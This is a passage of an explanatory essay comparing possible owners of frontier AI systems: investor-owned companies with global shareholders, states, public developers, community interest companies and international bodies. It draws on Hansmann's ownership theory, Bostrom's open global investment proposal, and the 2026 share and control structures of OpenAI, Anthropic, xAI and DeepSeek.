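# Who should own a powerful AI system meant for public benefit: companies, states, community interest companies or the United Nations

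## What it means to own an AI system, and who owns the leading ones now

The debate over AI ownership concerns who should control the most capable AI systems and who should receive the money they earn. Investor-owned companies hold nearly all of today's frontier AI systems, which are those among the most capable at a given time. Many people who expect such systems to affect everyone also want them to benefit everyone, but they disagree about which owner would bring that about. Some would keep the companies and distribute their shares worldwide. Others want a state to own the system outright, or to hold a partial stake for its citizens in companies that otherwise stay private. Another proposal is to use the community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that serve a community. The remaining candidates are the United Nations and a project that a group of states would own jointly.

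### Two rights

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control the firm and the right to its net earnings, which are whatever remains after the firm has met its costs. A practical reason to keep these rights together is that people who control a firm but get none of its net earnings have little incentive to produce any.

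Control here means the formal power to elect the board and to vote on mergers or dissolution. Shareholders in a large listed company often use that power so weakly that the managers in effect appoint themselves, but Hansmann still calls the shareholders owners.

The two rights can be held separately, as they are at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders kept a single "Class F" share, which they hold through a separate company. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an account of the revised prospectus. It has no financial value. Class N shares carry a full claim on the company's earnings but no vote, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. On Hansmann's definition, someone who has only Class N shares does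 not own any of Anthropic, though most newspapers would call that person a part-owner.

Nonprofits completely separate control from the right to profit. Somebody controls them, but nobody may take the surplus, and Hansmann describes them as ownerless. "Nobody" is therefore a possible answer to who should own an AI system.

Why does ownership land with one group and not another? Hansmann's answer is a sum. Take all the groups that deal with a firm, such as lenders, workers, suppliers and customers, and number them 1 to n. If group j owns the firm, the total cost is

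O(j) + K(1, j) + K(2, j) + … + K(n, j)

where O(j) is the cost of ownership by that group (bearing the risk, watching the managers, reaching collective decisions) and each K is the cost of dealing with one of the groups by contract while group j is in charge. The efficient owner is the group that makes the total smallest. Investors often win because lending money to a firm for decades is dangerous unless the lender also controls it, and because they can spread their risk. But the sum counts only people who deal with the firm. A system powerful enough to matter to the whole world would also affect people who never bought anything from its developer, and most arguments for public ownership start from them.

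Regulation is different from ownership. A regulator can forbid a use, require a test or impose a fine, whoever owns the system. The owner decides everything the law leaves open, including what to build next, whom to hire and whether to sell, and keeps the surplus.

Even so, ownership and regulation can sometimes substitute for each other. Before American states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century, Hansmann notes, only mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, could sell whole-life insurance in the United States. Customers knew that an investor-owned insurer could gamble with their premiums or pay them out as dividends. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers set up cooperatives to make fertiliser because they could not tell what commercial fertiliser contained. Investor-owned firms won that market back once buyers could check the quality,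 partly thanks to federal disclosure rules. By the same logic, the case for a special owner of AI is strongest where outsiders cannot inspect the system well enough to write rules for it.

### What there is to own

Shareholders own shares in a company, and the company owns the assets and contracts that together make up a working AI system. If the company fails to pay its creditors, they can seize those assets.

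The most valuable part of an AI system is usually the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Unlike a power station or a railway, weights can be copied, so a thief or a licensed partner can have all of them while the owner still has them too. Some developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish their weights, and after that legal title gives little power over who uses them.

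Ownership also involves the computers, which developers often rent; the data, some of which they license from publishers; and the patents. Contracts matter as much as any of these. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reported that Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, which became non-exclusive in April 2026. Someone who bought every share in OpenAI would own a company still bound by that licence.

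No one can own an AI developer's staff. Hansmann points out that for a firm to own the people who work for it would be slavery. An owner can offer pay and a purpose, but employees can still leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Altman returned within days. A state or a UN agency that acquired a developer's weights and computers would immediately face the same risk that the staff would leave.

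### The legal forms

An ordinary company has shareholders who elect the directors and share the profits. Fan and Nguyen explain that in a start-up funded by venture capital, the investors also take board seats and preferred shares with special privileges, and a group of them often ends up with most of the votes. They link the unusual structures at several AI developers to worries about safety.

A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. It can still issue shares and pay dividends. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form.

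A company limited by guarantee is a type of British company that has members but no shares. The members promise to pay a small sum if the company fails. Non-profits commonly use this form. Because the company has no shares to sell, it has to fund itself from income, gifts and loans.

A community interest company, or CIC, is a British limited company that must serve a community. An "asset lock" stops its owners from stripping its assets. Unlike a charity, it is a trading business, and some CICs can issue shares.

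A state enterprise is a business that a government owns through shares or under a special statute. Ministers or their appointees usually choose the board, and any surplus belongs to the treasury. Hansmann regards a democratic government as roughly a consumer cooperative, with citizens as the customers who own it.

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states create by treaty and join as members. It has its own legal personality, so it can sign contracts and hold property. The United Nations is the best-known example. It has no shareholders. Its member governments control it by voting, and the treaty sets how much each vote counts.

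### Who owns the leading developers in December 2026

OpenAI's ownership is the hardest to establish because its shares do not trade on an exchange. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the public benefit corporation that runs the business has been controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has no owner. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts the Foundation's holding at 26 per cent and Microsoft's at 27, and reports that only the Foundation can appoint the board. Those percentages date from the restructuring. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, about a seventh of the company, so the two holdings are probably nearer 22 and 23 per cent unless either party bought more. The Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI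 Equity and Share Rights* (2026). SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, holds about 13 per cent for a total outlay of $64.6 billion, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). This figure is firmer because it comes from SoftBank's own results of 10 November.

Anthropic's prospectus gives more precise figures. Amazon has 14.7 per cent of the stock and Google 13.7 per cent, all in non-voting Class N shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's holding would reach 23.8 per cent if it converted all its loan notes. Each of the seven co-founders has between 241 and 246 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and together they have fewer shares than Amazon. The Class F share lets them outvote everyone else, but it does not give them control of the board. A separate body,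 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no shares of its own. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company. Many pension and index funds hold Alphabet's shares, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, keep about half the votes through a class of shares with ten votes each.

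Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in 2026. On 30 June, Musk controlled 48.4 per cent of SpaceX, counting options and stock units, and more than 85 per cent of the votes. These figures come from a filing with the US securities regulator, as reported in 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026). SpaceX then bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in shares, which reduced Musk's share of the vote by less than one percentage point, according to the same article.

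Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, owns 67.4 per cent of the company, down from 81.65 per cent in June, according to registry filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that investors in the second funding round hold 17.265 per cent through a partnership and have no votes. A company that Liang owns manages the partnership. State capital, including the telephone operators China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied 27 per cent of that round, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, which works out at a little under 5 per cent of DeepSeek.

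China's national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek and was the only outside investor in that round to receive votes and avoid a five-year ban on selling, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. The fund put in about $150 million in June, which was well below its original plan, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Its stake was about 0.3 per cent at the valuation of the time, so any influence Beijing has over DeepSeek can hardly come from the shares.

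States other than China and the United States have also invested in leading AI companies. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned fund that invests for the public), put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds. Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* values that stake at about $15 billion at the offer price, or 1 per cent of the company. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment firm with the state fund Mubadala as a founding partner. It has backed Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, and its unrealised gain on Anthropic alone was about $20 billion after the first day of trading, Gulf News reported. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI, a stake due to convert into SpaceX shares, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). These holdings have made large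 gains on paper, but none comes close to giving its owner control, and the voting rules at Anthropic and SpaceX would prevent even a far larger shareholder from gaining it.

### What a frontier developer costs

Anthropic's share offering on 19 November 2026 was the largest on record. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81.3 billion, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17.1 per cent. Alongside the offering, seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had already raised $141.1 billion since its founding, of which it still held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than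 in all of 2025.

OpenAI is under more financial pressure. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. In November OpenAI raised $11 billion from investors including SoftBank and MGX at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, CNA reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. That covers about one quarter's loss at the current rate. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion or more but scaled back when technology shares fell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. It has also committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, a reported $300 billion from Oracle and $38 billion from Amazon,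 by HotHardware's tally.

DeepSeek, which became known for its cheap models, has also raised about 156 billion yuan (more than $20 billion) in two rounds this year. None of these companies is an example of getting frontier AI for only a few billion dollars.

### Four tests for an owner

One test for any proposed owner is therefore whether it can raise tens of billions of dollars, more than once and sometimes in a bad market, without giving up the control that was the reason for choosing it.

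Money is no use to an owner that can't run the system competently. The owner has to attract researchers, who are scarce and can leave at will. It also has to make technical decisions as fast as its rivals and keep the model's weights from being stolen.

Whether an owner is faithful to its purpose is harder to observe, since almost every developer claims a public purpose. The important questions are whether the owner keeps to that purpose when doing so means losing money or market share, and whether anyone has both the standing and the motive to object if it does not.

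Real control is the hardest test of ownership to settle from legal documents. The staff, a cloud supplier or the host state (the state where the people, computers and weights are located) may be able to stop or redirect the system when its legal owner cannot.

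## The case for investor-owned companies with shareholders around the world

Investors already own nearly all the frontier developers. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping it that way but making the investors a much larger and more international group. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean, roughly, AI capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. He calls his model very imperfect and defends it only in comparison with alternatives that have some realistic chance of happening.

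### Five conditions

One or more corporations would develop AGI under these conditions:

1. Investors from many countries hold the shares.
2. Governments make it hard for themselves, or anyone else, to seize the company.
3. The company governs itself more strictly than large companies usually do, for example with a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight.
4. The company works under a government's rules for responsible AI, or in partnership with that government.
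5. States add international agreements as far as they find them desirable and feasible.

The fifth condition imposes no obligations. The fourth leaves the host government free to ban an unsafe product or stop development altogether. The unusual condition is the second, under which the host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

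Since governments can break promises, Bostrom also suggests that the company keep some data centres and model weights abroad, where its host government could not seize them. He describes a shared off-switch for which several countries would each hold a cryptographic key. Each would regularly send a signed message to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a threshold of four messages, at least six would have to withhold their messages to stop the data centres. It is hard to imagine the US government agreeing to this. Copying weights to more countries also gives thieves more places to steal them from, and Bostrom accepts that security would limit how far the company could spread its assets.

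Bostrom describes two versions of the model and does not choose between them. In the one-company version, governments help a single "AGI Corp" get far ahead. They might subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that it can buy those rivals. The safety argument for this is that a company with a long lead can pause to test safeguards without losing the race. In the several-company version, competition lowers prices and no single firm has so much power, but if one company refuses to sell something dangerous, another may sell it instead.

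In June 2025, he thought the world already roughly resembled the several-company version. It has since moved closer, because anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, or in xAI through SpaceX, though those shares may not give them much voting power.

### Splitting the profit from the votes

Bostrom would let a company issue three classes of share with the same claim on profit but one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes could be open only to citizens of countries that had signed up to a responsible AI framework, with the 1,000-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. He sees the extra votes partly as something the United States could offer countries in return for joining its restrictions on AI chips.

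Suppose a company issues 1,000 shares of the first class, 100 of the second and just one of the third:

| Votes per share | Shares | Total votes | Share of votes | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33.3% | 90.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 33.3% | 0.09% |

The owner of the single share can't win a vote alone, but can block any decision that needs more than two-thirds of the votes. Together, that owner and the ten-vote shareholders control the company while receiving about 9 per cent of the profit. If the company raises money by selling another 1,000 one-vote shares, though, the single share drops from a third of the votes to a quarter.

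Anthropic's founders do not face that problem. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that their Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however much stock the company issues. Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. When the seven founders agree, they cast about 61 per cent of the votes while owning roughly 9 per cent of the stock. If they cannot reach a majority among themselves, the Class F votes split the same way as those of the other voting shareholders. Anthropic tells buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Bostrom says that both profit and votes should ideally be widely spread, but Anthropic has spread only the profit.

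Some critics object to how much of the wealth goes to the founders and early investors. Each founder planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth some $280 million at the offer price, and to keep about 70 times as many. These critics also think that the people who started and funded the leading developers sped up a dangerous race, and that anyone who refused to invest for that reason gets nothing.

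One answer is that these people invested under the rules of the time, and that confiscating their gains afterwards would damage the property rights on which the model depends. Governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, but Bostrom wants governments to promise not to impose special punitive taxes, and he doesn't say when a steep tax becomes punitive.

Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the company has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 per cent of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. That holding was worth about $70 billion at the offer price. These gifts are very large, but they don't change who controls the company. As Lichtenberg points out, the founders could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote.

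### Who would be included

Bostrom mainly compares the company model with a national programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. He argues that an American government project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere, although many people assume that a government project would be more representative than a company.

He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be one minus the American share of world population:

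1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates the coefficient for the world's stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Ownership of AGI Corp would therefore be very unequal, but less unequal than ownership of a nationalised project.

The comparison works for money. It works for influence only if votes follow shares, and at Anthropic they do not. Suppose the founders' special share takes 50.1 per cent of the votes and the rest are spread as unequally as the world's stocks. The coefficient for votes is then

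1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.90) ≈ 0.95

or 0.96 on Bostrom's higher estimate, about the same as for the national project. Even that is generous, since a united 50.1 per cent wins every ordinary vote.

People without savings would get no shares. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per head, but he thinks they would probably have less under an American government project or a privately held American company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. Taxes on the company and its shareholders would fund public services in many countries, though he admits that most of the company's own tax would go to the country where it is incorporated. In the version with several companies, competition would also lower prices, passing some of the profit to customers.

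Buying shares for the poor is expensive. At the offering, even a 1 per cent stake in Anthropic, like that of Singapore's GIC, cost about $15 billion, which most poor countries could not afford. Later buyers have also missed the gains that GIC made.

Bostrom also considers the reply that the distribution of shares might hardly matter. If AI opened up the resources of space, one owner with 1,000 galaxies could give away 0.1 per cent of them and provide every living person with about ten solar systems. He does not rely on this argument because, he says, such wealth may never come, and people who want reassurance before superintelligence arrives will probably find an ordinary shareholding more convincing.

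### Incentives and practicality

Nationalisation would take something from the people who now run and fund the AI companies, so they would fight it, whereas open global investment would let them keep what they have. Bostrom also wants politicians and wealthy people in many countries to own shares, because they would then lose money if a government seized the company. Multinationals already do something similar when they build in countries with weak courts with prominent local families as co-investors. These rewards for the powerful, which critics dislike, therefore help protect the model.

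Bostrom hopes that foreign rivals would invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country, and feel less need to race. This is the weakest part of the argument. The United States screens foreign investment and can block even a large minority stake in a sensitive company. It might also stop AGI Corp from selling its best systems abroad, which would leave foreign shareholders with dividends but without the technology. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China would not abandon their own programmes at present. He claims only that they might pursue them a little less urgently, and that a purely American project would alarm them more.

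His practical argument is stronger. Company law already exists, courts know how to apply it, and private investors can supply the money. Anthropic's $81 billion share offering, more than a year after his paper, supports the point about investors. A joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a satellite network, would first need an agreement between governments and then a great deal of their money. It would also struggle to keep its research secret with staff from many countries.

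Bostrom grants that a treaty project might look more legitimate than a foreign company, and that China might conceivably close its own programme in favour of a joint one, though it would never do so for an American corporation. He thinks either outcome is remote.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

AGI Corp could be an ordinary company or a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

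Delaware's General Corporation Law does not rank the three or give a formula for weighing them. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not decide something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board would probably meet this standard whether it delayed a model for six months of safety tests or released it on time because it feared that a less careful rival would take the market.

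Very few people can sue directors over how they balance competing interests. In a listed company, plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Someone who lost a job to the company's AI, or was harmed by it, cannot sue under this rule without owning shares, because the directors' duty to balance creates no duty to the wider public. Bostrom lists lawsuits over the public mission among the ways foreign governments could influence AGI Corp, but only governments that have bought enough stock could bring them.

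Even a successful plaintiff may not recover damages from the directors, since a charter can protect them if they got the balance wrong without a conflict of interest. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law does not require an outside audit. Since 2020, the board and an ordinary majority of the voting stock have been able to drop the company's public benefit status, unless the charter requires more.

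The duty therefore does more to protect directors who give up profit than to make them do so. That protection has some value. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, and a shareholder who bought after reading that warning would have weak grounds for complaint. But Bostrom notes that directors of ordinary American companies already have considerable freedom to look beyond immediate profit, so the legal form makes less difference than its name suggests.

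### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial interest in the company power over its board. The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Neither the public nor any government has a vote in choosing them.

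At the end of October 2026 the Trust had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, which seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds.

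The Trust picks most of the directors through a special share called Class T, and the founders normally pick the rest through their Class F share. The trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

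A power to appoint directors matters only if the trustees use it. In early October the board had seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill, but loops found that one of those four had been empty since May. That left the Trust with three of the six sitting directors instead of the majority it could have appointed. In a tied vote, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding say.

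Changing the arrangement is difficult but possible. Under the pre-offering charter, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Anthropic had not published the separate trust agreement when loops wrote, but it said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, and that the required majority would rise over time. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' part of that power presumably comes from Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders, have no financial value and carry votes on only a few matters.

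For now the founders have the stronger position, provided they stay united and keep the staff's support. That changes if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days, because the Class F share disappears. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by outsiders to replace it. The Trust would still elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone not committed to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, although the new shareholder electing them would be unlikely to hold them to this.

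Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary shares that the Trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported, citing CNBC. An earlier draft also stated that the company's decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors still bought the stock, so a company can raise enormous sums without giving the buyers control, at least in a good market.

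### Would shareholders accept a catastrophe risk for higher returns?

A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, while the victims of a disaster could lose far more. That gives investors a reason to favour risks that the public would refuse. Bostrom replies that shareholders also have to live in the world AGI creates, so they would care about more than their dividends. This reply is convincing for the very worst outcomes, which would kill the shareholders too, but less so for harms that fall mainly on other people, or where investors believe the danger is small.

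He also points out that a dangerous project at a company would need approval from both the company and the host government, whereas a state project would need only the government's. Having two possible vetoes is safer than having one, provided that each party is willing to use its own.

Competition makes Anthropic less willing to slow AI development. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as saying that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will take further steps to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If a company with a public purpose, a trust and a founders' veto over its other shareholders will not slow down alone, spreading its shares more widely is unlikely to change that.

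In the version with several companies, most of the restraint would therefore have to come from government rules. Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up if AI advanced very quickly. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. He concedes that the more closely the government was involved, the more assurance investors would need that it would not take the company from them.

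## The case for full state ownership

Bostrom's model depends on governments promising never to take AI companies from their shareholders. Supporters of full state ownership want a government to own a frontier developer. It could take over a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or build a public developer to compete with them. A takeover would bring staff, model weights and customers all at once, at a very high price. A public developer would leave the companies' property alone but would start far behind them.

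Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI is among the more likely to be nationalized, has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

### National laboratories

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier, a well-known security technologist, and Sanders proposed that the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors gave up on the two companies and they collapsed. Their essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, appeared in The Guardian and then on Schneier's site.

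The essay treats this as a real possibility because a frontier model is expensive to train and a newer one overtakes it within months, so its developer has little time to earn back the cost. The best models also perform similarly, which pushes prices down, and business customers are learning to use them more sparingly. Developers of open and Chinese models are only a few months behind and give theirs away.

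If a model costs $5 billion to train and stays competitive for six months, it has to earn about $830 million a month after running costs to break even. If rivals catch up in three months, the required amount doubles to about $1.7 billion a month. Faster progress can therefore make each model a worse investment even while more people use it.

After a takeover, the government would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, answerable to Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the data centres and charge regulated prices, as many water and electricity utilities do. Schneier and Sanders hope that developers would then train models only on properly licensed data, face no pressure from advertisers, and duplicate fewer of each other's training runs.

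Schneier and Sanders would also bring salaries into line with the civil service. They doubt that the remaining private labs could still pay much more to researchers who objected and left. Google probably could, using the profits from its advertising business. The US Energy Department avoids this problem at most of its laboratories by owning the site and hiring a university or company to run it, so the scientists are not civil servants. Schneier and Sanders cite the companies' talented scientists as a reason to save them, so it is odd that they would start by cutting pay sharply.

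Their point about free models also weakens their own case. If those models are only a few months behind the best ones, a government could run them on public computers without buying a company. A takeover makes sense only if the public gains a lot from having the best models a few months sooner, or from controlling what comes next.

### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Investors have so far been willing to buy Anthropic's shares. Orders for its November offering were about six times the shares available, according to a PitchBook analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares fell below the $83 offer price on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, then climbed to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They closed at $126 on 4 December,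 52 per cent above the offer price, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an analysis on a German investment site.

That price is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 9 per cent of the shares trade freely and a fairly small amount of buying can move it a long way. From 15 December, early shareholders may sell up to 303 million more shares, equal to a quarter of the freely traded stock.

The accounts don't settle the payback question either. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, but Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect the company to bring in more cash in a year than it spends until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. It has also committed to spending $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading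 in the biggest IPO on record*. Schneier and Sanders could still be right about the economics, but the collapse they were waiting for has not happened.

OpenAI is closer to failure. Its operating losses are much larger, and WPXI reports that it has postponed its share offering until next year. But if OpenAI alone failed, the new national laboratory would have to compete with Anthropic and Google for researchers while paying civil service salaries.

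### The argument from security

Another argument for state ownership is that advanced AI may matter so much in war that no private company should control it. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, come close to this position in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They argue that if AI ever threatens human existence, public employees should be the first to deal with it. These employees would probably work in a closed, classified facility, whereas a company has commercial reasons to release a system before testing it properly. The US government also has decades of experience in guarding nuclear weapons and dangerous disease samples.

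Sitaraman and Pascal worry about dependence too. They point to Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine and ask whether one person should be able to undermine US policy. A similar conflict arose over AI in February 2026. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industrial supply, to make Anthropic change its terms of service, and then designated the company a supply chain risk.

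Sitaraman and Pascal propose a public developer alongside regulated private ones, rather than nationalisation. But their security argument supports going further, because a public developer is little help if a private company builds the dangerous system first. To make sure that public employees handled that system, the government would have to take over the leading companies or forbid them to develop AI beyond a certain point.

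Critics think state ownership would make the danger worse. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), an article on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, warns that a government monopoly would concentrate power in the hands of politicians and their allies. It advises supporters to imagine their political opponents in charge, and prefers laws against particular dangerous uses. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, likewise said nationalisation would speed up a merger of corporate and government power, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

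The Anthropic dispute supports arguments both for and against state ownership. If the state had owned the company, no private firm could have limited what the military did with Claude. That worries anyone who thinks those limits were right, and state ownership would also remove one of the two vetoes that Bostrom counts in favour of private ownership.

### A public developer beside the companies

A state can avoid the fight over existing AI developers by building a new one. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. This could mean a public service that competes with private ones, a national agency similar to a health service, or library-like organisations that help people use a range of models. Some versions would rely on privately developed or open-source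 models, so public AI does not always mean that the state owns a frontier system.

Supporters see one advantage over regulation: officials who build and run AI learn things that they could not learn by writing rules for other people. Citizens could also influence a public service through votes or hearings. However, the state would have to pay the running costs and might face legal liability, and few people would use its models if private ones were much better.

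The idea of a public standard for private companies to beat comes from Schneier's March 2024 essay *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*. He compared public AI to roads and the postal service, which everyone can use. A public model would set a standard for price, quality and ethical conduct that companies would have to match or exceed to keep their customers. At that time he wanted public AI to counterbalance the companies and did not propose replacing them.

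This pressure works only if customers would switch to the public model. A public model nearly as good as the best private ones limits what companies can charge for ordinary work, but a poor one has little effect on their prices, however cheap it is.

Sitaraman and Pascal explain what the state would need to own. AI depends on chips, data centres, data, models and applications. They want the government to build public data centres, organise its own data, train models and hire many more technical staff. Even if only public agencies used the results, the government could stop buying from a contractor that charged too much. They would also regulate private companies in similar ways to utilities, for example by separating cloud providers from model developers so that a provider could not favour its own models.

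American programmes in 2024 were much smaller than this. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme to give researchers access to computers and data, relied on AI companies to contribute computing. The Energy Department requested $455 million for its plan to build AI for science and security. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing about every nine days.

Keeping up with the pace of AI development is another difficulty for public developers. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that position papers on government and AI often contain ideas that are six months out of date. Newer models overtake a frontier model within months, so a public developer with an annual budget cycle could end up funding a plan that is already outdated.

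Universal access also conflicts with the argument from security. If a system is too dangerous for a private company, a government can hardly offer it to everyone. Vincent and colleagues recognise that public AI would need some way to prevent misuse while staying accessible. A state would probably keep its most dangerous models to itself and give the public weaker ones, so only the weaker ones could push down private prices.

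### How a US takeover would work in law

A president cannot order a takeover without Congress's authorisation. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown* that President Truman had acted unlawfully when he ordered the seizure of American steel mills in 1952, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains. Under a 1945 law, a federal agency may establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if another law specifically authorises it. Congress would therefore have to pass an act to take over Anthropic, and probably also to set up a public developer as a government corporation.

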